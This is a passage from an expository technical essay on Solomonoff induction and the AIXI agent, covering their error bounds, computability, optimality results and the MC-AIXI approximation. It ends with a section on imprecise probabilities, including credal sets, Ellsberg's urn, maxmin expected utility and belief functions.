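whereas a probability distribution satisfies both with equality. The semimeasure loss at x is the difference ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1). For M, it is the probability that the machine writes exactly x and then nothing more. Researchers disagree about whether this missing probability means anything for an agent.

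On the toy machine, the loss appears after eight zeros. The conditional probability of another zero is M(000000000)/M(00000000), which is 0.5. The probability of a one is 0.004, and the remaining 0.496 is missing. Solomonoff's normalization removes the gap by rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to one:

Mₙ(xa) = Mₙ(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

where a is the next bit and Mₙ gives the empty string a probability of one. The ratio between the two predictions stays the same, here 129 to 1, so the normalized probability of another zero is 0.992. Normalization never lowers the probability of a string, so Mₙ keeps the dominance property that guarantees accurate prediction.

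Removing the programs that stop writing and rescaling the remaining probabilities would also close the gap, but the predictions can differ from those normalization gives. After seven zeros, the toy machine gives another zero a probability of 0.992, with or without normalization. Removing its third kind of program would lower this to 0.985.

The theory admits semimeasures because they let the class of hypotheses contain its own mixture. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, producing estimates that rise towards the true value but give no bound on the remaining error. M is lower semicomputable because a computer can run all programs, giving each a little time in turn, and add 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes writing x. By contrast, a mixture over only the computable probability distributions is not computable, so it falls outside its own class.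 Sterkenburg doubts that this advantage justifies using semimeasures, because M's predictions are not computable either, and the mixture over computable distributions has no missing probability and rests on a more natural assumption about the source.

### How much error, and when

Every computable source μ has a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)) in the mixture, so the general error bound ln(1/w) becomes

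Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( ξ(a | h) − μ(a | h) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

where h is the sequence before step t and a is the next bit. Solomonoff published the theorem in 1978. For M, the right-hand side also includes a constant that does not depend on μ. If the shortest description of the source takes 100 bits, the mixture's total expected squared error over all time is at most about 69. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, print the theorem with half this constant, which for bits is the correct bound if one counts only the error in the probability of a one.

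If the source is deterministic, one minus the probability that the mixture assigns to the true next bit, summed over all steps, is also at most K(μ) ln 2. With a 100-bit description, the mixture assigns the true next bit a probability below 1/2 at most 138 times, however long the sequence. If the source is random, even a forecaster who knows μ makes mistakes. When that forecaster makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a number that grows like √E.

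These bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose a source outputs zeros for a trillion steps and then switches to a complicated pattern. Its description includes both the switch and the pattern, and nearly all the error the bound allows may come after the switch.

The error also does not always shrink steadily. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones in a row, the probability M assigns to a zero coming next is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that writes a million ones and then a zero is shorter than one that writes 982,093 ones and then a zero. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter see some sense in extra caution at simple numbers, since real changes happen more often at simple numbers than at arbitrary numbers.

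A further bound, which uses a closely related measure of error, limits the error still to come after n bits to at most (K(μ | x) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant. Here x is the sequence so far, and K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest description of μ for someone who already has x. For a source that repeats one image whose shortest description takes a million bits, the bound starts at about 693,000. After the image has appeared once, the bound falls to a small number, because "repeat what you have just seen" describes the rest. An agent cannot use the bound to work out how much error may still lie ahead, because it does not know μ and no algorithm computes K.

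### How far a computer can get

A version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that M is not computable. If it were, a program could calculate M's prediction at every step and write a bit to which M gave a probability of at most one half. M's probability for the first t bits of this sequence would then be at most 2^(−t), which shrinks to zero as t grows. But the sequence would be computable, so by dominance, its probability would have to stay above some fixed positive number.

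The conditional predictions are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two estimates that rise at different times. Suppose the programs found so far that write x have a total probability of 1/4, and half of that comes from programs that have gone on to write a zero. The estimated probability of a zero is then 0.5. If the computer finds another program, with probability 1/4, that has just finished writing x, the estimate falls to 0.25. When that program writes a zero, the estimate rises to 0.75. The estimates do converge, so the predictions are limit computable, which means a program can produce a sequence of answers that approaches the right one. However, nobody can tell when an answer is close enough.

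Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method could improve on this with estimates that only rise. Given such a method, a program could write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed 0.5, write a 0, and repeat for ever. The predictor would then favour the wrong bit infinitely often on a computable sequence, which the error bound rules out.

Leike and Hutter worked out how computable each version of the prior is.

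| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Prediction of what follows a string |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable, not computable | Limit computable, not lower semicomputable |
| M, normalized | Limit computable, not lower semicomputable | Limit computable, not lower semicomputable |
| M without the programs that stop writing | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| The same, normalized | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

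Leike and Hutter (2015) proved the negative results in the last two rows only for specially built universal machines, which they describe in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. For each number n, such a machine has a special program that writes an opening string identifying n, then puts n through an infinite series of checks. It writes another zero each time n passes, so it writes for ever only if n passes every check. For a suitable choice of checks, no computer can determine which numbers pass them all, even if it may revise its answer any finite number of times. Removing the programs that stop writing would reveal the answer, because the special program would then add to the probability of its opening string only if n passed every check. Removing those programs is therefore less computable than the other repair for the missing probability, although it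 is the more obvious one.

Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal, since an ideal that no computer can approach is useless in practice. M and its normalized version meet this requirement. Solomonoff, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, claims that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Rathmanner and Hutter compare the theory to perfect play in chess. A complete search of the game tree would produce perfect play, but real programs only approximate it. One of their examples of a practical approximation to the theory is context tree weighting, which assumes that the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits and averages over every tree-shaped rule of that kind. The number of rules grows doubly exponentially with the depth of the tree, but the algorithm computes the average exactly and efficiently.

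However, an approximation loses the guarantee that makes the ideal attractive. To make a prediction, an agent must stop the calculation at some point, and if its stopping rule is computable, it becomes a computable predictor. Putnam's argument then yields a computable sequence that the agent never learns to predict well. Context tree weighting may be an excellent predictor, but its success must come from how well its restricted model class fits the data.

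### The case that this solves induction

According to Rathmanner and Hutter, Solomonoff solved inductive reasoning in much the same sense as classical logic solves deductive reasoning. They present his theory as combining two old principles. The universal prior follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations by giving every computable hypothesis a positive weight. It also follows William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest explanation by giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

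Part of their case is that the theory applies broadly, because scientific models consist of precise rules that a computer can follow, with random input where the model calls for chance. The method can still work when the source is incomputable. For example, a coin might have a bias that no program can calculate, but Laplace's rule of succession, which is a short program, still learns to predict it. M's expected total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the predictor's complexity times ln 2, plus a constant, so M does nearly as well as Laplace's rule on any such coin.

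An agent that predicts with M can also become confident of a general law, such as that a slot machine always pays. An agent that uses Laplace's rule never does, because its uniform prior gives that hypothesis a probability of zero. Under the universal prior, "always" is one of the simplest hypotheses, so it starts with substantial weight. On the toy machine, only two explanations remain after a hundred zeros: a program that repeats zero forever and a program that copies a hundred random bits that happen to be zeros. The odds are 2⁹⁸ to 1 in favour of the first.

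Bayes' rule does not determine what prior an agent should give a theory invented after the data are collected. Advocates also claim that the universal prior solves this problem, because it already gives every computable theory a weight of 2^(−K), regardless of when anyone thinks of it. A theory that fits the data only because it lists them needs a program at least as long as the shortest description of the data, so its weight is correspondingly small.

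These are real advantages over a prior on a short list of hypotheses, but they do not answer Hume's question of why the future should resemble the past. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that we generally cannot know how similar the two will be. Their bound on future error grows with the extra description that a change requires, so it guarantees little if the future is very different. Sterkenburg adds that computability is itself an assumption about the world. The theory's justification, like that of other Bayesian methods, is therefore relative to an assumption, though an unusually weak one.

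Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity contributes anything. M's predictions converge because of dominance, which any set of positive weights on the same hypotheses provides. The advocates' best answer is that favoring simple hypotheses lowers the error bound for simple sources. A prior that gave a simple source a weight of one in a trillion trillion would still converge, but its error bound would be 55, compared with 7 for the universal prior if the source had a 10-bit description. Rathmanner and Hutter maintain that no other reasonable prior gives substantially better bounds. This answer depends on how simplicity is measured, since a source with a 10-bit description on one universal machine may need a far longer one on another.

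## AIXI: choosing actions under the universal prior

An agent that predicts with the universal prior still needs a rule for choosing actions. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed that the agent use the prior as its model of the environment and take whichever action has the highest expected reward in that model. He called this agent AIXI. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but the theorems about AIXI support a weaker claim. No computer can run AIXI, but it defines exactly what a Bayesian agent with the universal prior would do.

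### From programs to an action

Let m be the last step whose reward the agent cares about. At step t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−|q|)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program q that outputs the percepts e₁…eₘ when a universal Turing machine runs it on the actions a₁…aₘ.

Each program q is a complete hypothesis about the environment. It reads the agent's actions one at a time and writes a percept after each, before reading the next. Its weight is 2^(−|q|), as in Solomonoff's theory. The first t − 1 actions and percepts are the ones that actually occurred, so the sum leaves out any program that would have produced a different percept at any point. AIXI learns only by this elimination. Bayes' rule would also divide the surviving weights by their total, but that would not change which action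 is best.

For each possible future, the sum over programs measures how probable the percepts are if the agent takes the actions in that future. The formula multiplies this by the future's total reward. The agent evaluates the maxima and sums backwards from the last step, m. At step m, for every possible history, it picks the action with the highest total reward on average over the possible percepts. At step m − 1, it picks the best action given what it will do at step m, and so on back to the present. The Bellman equation for POMDPs does the same calculation with belief states in place of histories.

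AIXI can also handle random environments. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives an equivalent formula that replaces the sum over programs with a Bayesian mixture in which each environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). Kim and Lee use "AIXI" for the optimal policy in a mixture over any countable class, but most authors reserve it for the universal prior.

Hutter's formula ignores programs that stop writing before step m, including any rewards they would give before they stop. Leike uses a definition of value that counts those rewards and adds nothing afterwards, so his agent treats the missing probability as a future without reward. He also discounts later rewards instead of fixing a last step. According to Hutter, the only substantial choice left to the designer is how far ahead the agent looks.

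A POMDP agent assigns probabilities to hidden states, but AIXI's formula represents the interaction only as actions and percepts. Any hidden states are inside the programs. Hutter models the environment as a machine with a work tape that the agent cannot read, and a program for the tiger problem can store the tiger's position there. Suppose the history has already ruled out everything except programs that follow the rules of the game. After one growl on the left, the programs with the tiger on the left hold 85% of the remaining weight. Summing over programs therefore gives the same result as the belief update, although the agent started with no concept of a tiger. However, AIXI has to keep its whole history instead of just a belief state.

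### When information is worth its cost

Like an agent planning in a POMDP, AIXI needs no special rule to gather information. A small example shows when it will do so. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent believes that action B either always gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0, with probability 0.6.

With one step left, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4, so the agent takes A. With two steps left, it can try B and then decide. If B pays, the agent takes B again and collects 2 in total. If B does not pay, the agent switches to A and collects 0.5. Trying B first is therefore worth

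0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1

while starting with A is worth 1.0 at most. The agent gives up 0.1 on the first step in expectation and gains more than that on the second.

The agent gains because the order of the maxima and sums in AIXI's formula lets it choose its second action separately for each possible first percept. If it had to fix both actions in advance, it could do no better than take A twice. Taking B and then A is worth 0.9, and taking B twice is worth 0.8.

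More generally, if B pays with probability p and n steps remain, the agent should try B first whenever p > 1/(n + 1). Under the universal prior, p depends on the lengths of programs. Suppose that only two programs fit the history, and the one in which B pays is k bits longer. Then p = 1/(2ᵏ + 1), and the agent tries B only if more than 2ᵏ steps remain. For k = 10, more than 1,024 steps must remain. An agent that underestimates the value of exploring may therefore never try B and never discover its error.

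### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI is optimal on average by definition, since it maximizes the weighted average of a policy's values in all the environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, describes this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

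Hutter suggests that maximizing expected reward under the universal prior might be enough to consider AIXI optimal. The traditional Bayesian solution for choosing among slot machines with unknown payout rates also maximizes expected reward, under a uniform prior over the rates, and statisticians widely regard it as optimal without further proof. The comparison is fair, but it means the case for AIXI's optimality is only as convincing as the case for its prior.

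Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This follows because every environment has positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average.

Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, one policy always chooses A. Any rival that behaves differently first departs from it after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is A and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good in every environment. Since even the policy of always choosing A is Pareto optimal, Pareto optimality gives no reason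 to prefer AIXI.

A more demanding standard compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward per step approaches the best attainable average as the agent's lifespan m grows. (Strictly, there is one policy for each lifespan.) No policy can be self-optimizing for all computable environments, because some contain traps like those in Hutter's example with actions α and β.

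Hutter's main positive result is that a Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimizing for its class whenever any policy is. Write π for the Bayes-optimal policy and π′ for some self-optimizing policy, and let each policy's shortfall in ν be the gap between its average reward there and the best attainable. Since π has the highest weighted average reward,

Σ w(ν) · shortfall(π, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · shortfall(π′, ν)

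The right-hand side tends to zero as m grows. No shortfall is negative and every weight is positive, so each shortfall of π also tends to zero. The result covers classes such as bandit problems, repeated games, prediction problems and MDPs in which the agent can always return to any state.

The inequality also limits the theorem's guarantee at any given time. If π′ has an average shortfall of 0.001 and the true environment has a weight of 0.01, the shortfall of π in that environment could still be as large as 0.1. An environment with a long description has a weight far smaller than 0.01, so the guarantee may not be useful for a very long time.

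A larger gap between this theorem and AIXI is that the theorem applies to an agent whose mixture contains only the environments in the favourable class. AIXI's mixture contains all computable environments, including the traps, so the guarantee does not apply to AIXI even when the true environment is a simple slot machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some choices of universal prior keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. Veness and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that AIXI will rapidly learn an accurate model and proceed to act optimally.

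AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, with the same bound on total squared error as Solomonoff induction, K(μ) ln 2. Hutter shows with an example that no comparable bound holds for reward. One action out of a very large number always gives a reward of 1, all the others give 0, and the rewarded action has no short description. If there are about a million actions, the environment takes about 20 bits to describe, and the bound on prediction error is about 14. But whatever order an agent tries the actions in, there is some such environment where it fails about a million times before it succeeds. Its predictions can be accurate throughout, because predicting a reward of 0 is nearly always right. In general, the number of unrewarded actions can grow like 2^K(μ), while the bound on prediction error grows only like K(μ).

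Hutter nevertheless conjectured in 2003 that AIXI's share of wrong decisions tends to zero in every environment of practical relevance. Leike cites later work by Laurent Orseau showing that a Bayes-optimal agent does not always converge to optimal behaviour in computable environments, and concludes that his own results undermine all of AIXI's existing optimality properties. That conclusion seems right for anyone who wants a guarantee that does not depend on the prior, but for a Bayesian who accepts the prior, AIXI is still optimal on average.

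### Scoring an agent's intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's goal into a measure of intelligence. They wanted to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, so they defined the intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all computable environments and V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν from the start. An agent scores well if it earns a lot of reward in many environments, with simple environments counting most.

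The two-action example is a small version of this, with two environments weighted 0.4 and 0.6. Over two steps, always taking A scores 0.5 per step, always taking B scores 0.4, and trying B first and then adapting scores 0.55. The last policy has the highest possible score because it is Bayes-optimal. Likewise, AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence by definition, provided the measure and the agent use the same weights, so its top score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

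Leike argues that the measure is highly subjective, since a change of prior can make the same agent's score arbitrarily low. Genewein and colleagues suggest that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for a system that has to be useful in this one. The measure is also incomputable, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

### Computing AIXI

AIXI is harder to compute than the universal prior, whose predictions a program can approach in the limit. In 2003 Hutter described AIXI as computable in the same sense, but Leike later proved that it isn't. He also proved that for any ε > 0 there is a limit-computable policy whose value is always within ε of the best.

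The difference comes from ties. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of the values of two actions. If one action is better, its estimate will eventually stay higher. If the two are exactly equal, the estimates may change places forever, and the program may never settle on either. An agent that tolerates a small loss can avoid this by keeping its current choice until the other action's estimate is ahead by a fixed margin. Because the estimates converge, it will switch only finitely often.

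Hutter also constructed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl. It considers all programs of at most l bits that run for at most t units of time per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come, and AIXItl uses only estimates that provably never exceed the true value. At every step it runs all the programs and takes the action from the one with the highest such estimate. According to Hutter, AIXItl is effectively more intelligent than any other agent limited to length l and time t.

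AIXItl needs far more time than those agents, on the order of t · 2ˡ per step. If t is a microsecond and l is 100 bits, which is very little room for a nontrivial program, choosing one action takes about 10²⁴ seconds, or roughly three million times the age of the universe.

### A version that runs

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could run in reasonable time. Their agent, MC-AIXI, replaces both halves of the formula. In place of the mixture over programs, it uses context tree weighting, adapted so that its tree-shaped rules can also depend on the agent's recent actions. Simpler rules have more weight, as in the universal prior.

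MC-AIXI approximates the maxima and sums with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures. Each simulated future starts from the present history and follows a tree of actions and percepts, favouring actions that have done well or that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the search adds a branch and continues with random actions to a fixed depth. It then updates its estimates along the path using the total reward. In noughts and crosses, with 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, an exact calculation nine moves ahead would have to consider more than 10⁴⁷ futures. MC-AIXI needed only 2,500 simulations per move to play close to optimally against an opponent that moved at random.

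The agent spent thousands of steps learning each game, often by taking random actions. The researchers then turned off the random exploration and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 steps. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each action, continues with random actions and averages the results.

| Test | Steps of learning | Average reward per step, tree search | Average reward per step, simpler planner |
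|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger problem, an agent that knows the rules and opens a door once it has heard two more growls from one side than the other earns about 1.08 per step on average, so MC-AIXI's score of 1.12 is as good as optimal play with a little luck. MC-AIXI started without the rules and learned them from 25,000 steps of experience, although each decision then took more than ten seconds of search. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.06, and MC-AIXI matched it.

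The tree search helped a lot only in the extended tiger game, where the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up, so it has to plan a sequence of several steps. On most of the other tests, the simpler planner did about as well. Veness and colleagues attributed this to their modest choice of problems, in which an accurate model matters more than long plans. MC-AIXI also matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every test where the researchers could compare them.

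The hardest test was a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. The agent observed only the walls around it, any ghosts or food in a direct line of sight, whether food was close enough to smell, and whether a power pill was active. Its scores rose with experience and search time. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

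These results show that the theory can guide the design of a working agent, but MC-AIXI only roughly approximates AIXI. Its model class contains only trees of limited depth, and its designers thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. Planning far enough ahead to explore in the Bayes-optimal way also took too much computation, so the agent needed random actions. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well AIXI's way of valuing information would work.

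Some later approximations restrict the hypotheses to programs that run quickly, while Kim and Lee's agent predicts its own future reward instead of its percepts. According to Genewein and colleagues, a large neural network trained to predict sequences from enough different sources could, in principle, approach Solomonoff's predictor, and a planning method could then use its predictions to choose actions. They suggest that training large language models may already be a limited version of the first step, but say the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive. They also concede that practical, scalable algorithms derived from AIXI remain elusive, and that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of recent progress in AI.

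## Belief as a set of probabilities, and other graded representations

The universal prior gives every percept a probability, even before the agent has seen anything. Some philosophers and statisticians argue that evidence can be too limited to support any single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out their case, which rests partly on the distinction between the weight of evidence (how much there is) and its balance (which way it points). Suppose an agent has seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and knows nothing about a second coin. A Bayesian who treats heads and tails alike gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, a number that reflects the balance of the evidence but not its weight.

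A Bayesian can correctly reply that the difference affects how the agent would learn. Under Laplace's rule of succession, one more head raises the probability of heads to 0.505 for the first coin and to 0.67 for the second. But a single bet placed now has the same expected value on either coin, so the agent has no reason to prefer the well-tested one.

The case is stronger when there is no symmetry to suggest a number. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An agent that assigns probability 0.4 to the next object being toothpaste must be willing to buy a one-dollar bet on toothpaste for anything under 40 cents and to sell one for anything over 40 cents. It therefore finds at least one side of the bet acceptable at any price, whereas an agent that had suspended judgement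 could turn down both.

A subjective Bayesian can reply that any coherent number will do, but this concedes that the number does not come from the evidence.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people make choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each winning bet pays $100.

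| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 to 67 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33 to 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

Many people prefer "red" to "black" and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. For someone who maximizes expected payoff, the first preference requires r > b, but the second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no probabilities satisfy both. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in paying $100 instead of nothing on yellow.

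A set of probabilities can accommodate the choices. Let r be 1/3 and let b take any value from 0 to 2/3. If the agent ranks bets by their lowest expected payoff over this set, "red" beats "black" by 33 to 0, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 67 to 33.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest another explanation, that people suspect whoever offers a bet of having an advantage. A Bayesian with a single distribution can share that suspicion. Some later experiments found the pattern less often than the literature had assumed. In the urn example, a preference for known odds is incompatible with a single distribution over the colours, but this does not settle whether the preference is rational. The argument from thin evidence is the better reason for thinking that it can be.

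### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set represents an agent's belief as the set of all probability distributions the agent has not ruled out. Isaac Levi developed the idea in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), and Peter Walley built a general statistical theory on it in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) use the standard definition of a credal set as a nonempty, closed, convex set of distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

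For a credal set C and a payoff f that depends on the state of the world, the lower and upper expectations are

L(f) = min over p in C of E_p[f]

U(f) = max over p in C of E_p[f]

A set of probability distributions gives each quantity f a lower expectation L(f) and an upper expectation U(f). Since U(f) = −L(−f), either function determines the other. When the agent learns something, it conditions every distribution in the set on the evidence. In some problems this widens the range of probabilities for an event whatever the agent observes, an effect called dilation.

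Walley interprets L(f) as the highest price the agent would pay for f and U(f) as the lowest price at which it would sell. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies the theory to another of Ellsberg's examples, in which one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls and a second has 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour less when the ball comes from the second urn. With any single prior, the values of the red and black bets on the same urn must add up to $100. But if the probability of red in the second urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on that urn has a lower expectation of $40 and an upper expectation of $60.

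As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains, Walley's theory drops the betting argument's assumption of a single price for each bet and keeps three conditions:

- L(f) is at least the smallest amount that f can pay.
- L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g).
- Multiplying f by a positive number multiplies L(f) by the same number.

The second condition is an inequality because one payoff can offset the risk in another. Bets on red and on black from the second urn are worth $40 each, but together they pay $100 for certain. An agent's buying prices satisfy the three conditions exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of probability distributions. Credal sets therefore have a betting justification much like the one for single distributions, but with a weaker premise.

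Convexity is harder to justify. Levi took the set to represent unresolved conflict between distributions, and regarded every weighted average of them as a possible resolution. But an average can lack a property that the distributions share. Suppose p gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, q gives each 2/3, and both treat the events as independent. Their equal average gives each event a probability of 1/2, but the probability that both occur is 5/18, and independence would require 1/4.

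Convexity also hides differences between kinds of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* retells an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin about two tennis matches. An agent has never heard of either player in the first match. In the second, it knows that one player is far better but not which. Its probabilities that the first server will win the second match should cluster near 0 and 1, but convexity adds every value in between, so the two matches end up with nearly the same set. Gärdenfors and Sahlin distinguished the matches by also grading how reliable each distribution is. For an agent that looks only at lower expectations, convexity makes no difference, because adding averages to a set never changes the minimum.

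### Axioms for the worst case

Savage's axioms lead to a single distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), gave axioms that lead to a credal set. Their acts assign a lottery over outcomes to each state, which makes it possible to mix two acts, for example by tossing a coin to decide which one to carry out. The axioms are:

- Completeness and transitivity: the agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings never go round in a circle.
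- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts in the same proportion with an act that gives the same result in every state leaves their order unchanged.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
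- Non-degeneracy: the agent prefers some act to some other.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C such that the agent ranks each act f by

min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

The set C is unique. Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility, and it is the same as maximizing the lower expectation of utility.

Ellsberg's 90-ball urn illustrates the two unusual axioms. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of zero. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, it wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture has a lower expectation of $33. Uncertainty aversion permits the agent to prefer the mixture. The usual independence axiom, which covers mixing with any act, would require indifference between the mixture and either bet. Certainty-independence is weaker because it covers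 only mixing with acts that have the same result in every state, and these do not reduce the agent's exposure to the urn's unknown composition in this way.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken independence but keep completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to rank every pair of acts. Their theorem therefore gives little help to someone who objects to that requirement in Savage's theory. They also derive the set of probabilities from the agent's choices, so a large set might reflect either thin evidence or a pessimistic attitude to stronger evidence.

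### Three decision rules

Maximizing the lower expectation is only one way to choose with a credal set. Levi proposed E-admissibility, which permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Walley favoured maximality, which rules out an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Suppose the probability p that the tiger is on the left lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent must choose one of four options.

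| Option | Pays if left | Pays if right | Expected value at p = 0.3 | Expected value at p = 0.7 | Highest lower expectation | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on left | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bet on right | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Take 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No | No | No |

All three rules reject the 2, since each bet is worth at least 3. They disagree about the 4, which has the highest lower expectation but is never the best option, because one of the bets is worth at least 5 whatever p is. The 4 is still maximal, because neither bet beats it for every p in the range.

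If the agent may toss a coin to decide which bet to take, it can expect 5 wherever the tiger is. The coin toss then has the highest lower expectation, and the 4 is no longer maximal. As Kosoy notes, randomizing can strictly improve the worst case for an agent with a credal set, but never helps an agent with a single prior. The mathematics is the same as for a game against an opponent who wants the agent to lose, although here the opponent only represents the agent's aversion to uncertainty.

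Whether a credal set is convex can change which options are E-admissible. If the sure payment were 6 instead of 4, it would be the best option at p = 0.5 but not at 0.3 or 0.7. It would therefore be E-admissible if the credal set included every value from 0.3 to 0.7, but not if the set contained only the two endpoints.

E-admissibility and maximality often permit several options without ranking them, which is different from being indifferent between them. An agent indifferent between the two bets would take the left-hand one if it paid an extra cent, but an agent using E-admissibility may still take either. Jon Williamson objects that this incomparability leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that representing options as incomparable was one of the reasons for using credal sets. This is a fair answer for a single choice, but a series of individually permissible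 choices can leave the agent worse off than it needed to be.

The lower expectation nearly always gives a definite answer, but it reflects only the worst case. For an agent that can't randomize, E-admissibility seems the better test of whether an option makes sense given the agent's beliefs, but the lower expectation is easier to defend when the agent needs a guarantee.

### Belief functions, possibility measures and ranks

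Several other theories grade belief without using a single distribution. Suppose a guard says the tiger is on the left. With probability 0.9 the guard has seen the tiger, and otherwise the statement is no evidence of where the tiger is.

In the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, evidence distributes a total mass of one over sets of possibilities. Here 0.9 goes to "left" and 0.1 to "left or right". The belief in a proposition is the total mass of the sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is one minus the belief in its negation. "Left" has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1, while "right" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.1. Every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set, in this case the set of all distributions that give "left" a probability of at least 0.9.

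The theory adds a rule for combining independent evidence. The agent multiplies the masses from two sources, assigns each product to the overlap between the two sets, discards the products whose sets don't overlap and rescales the rest. If a second, equally reliable guard also says "left", the belief in "left" rises to 0.99. If the second guard says "right", the agent discards 81% of the mass, and after rescaling each side has a belief of 0.47 and a plausibility of 0.53. Discarding so much mass is the most questionable part of the rule, because it leaves the agent with a narrow range around one half when its two sources contradict each other.

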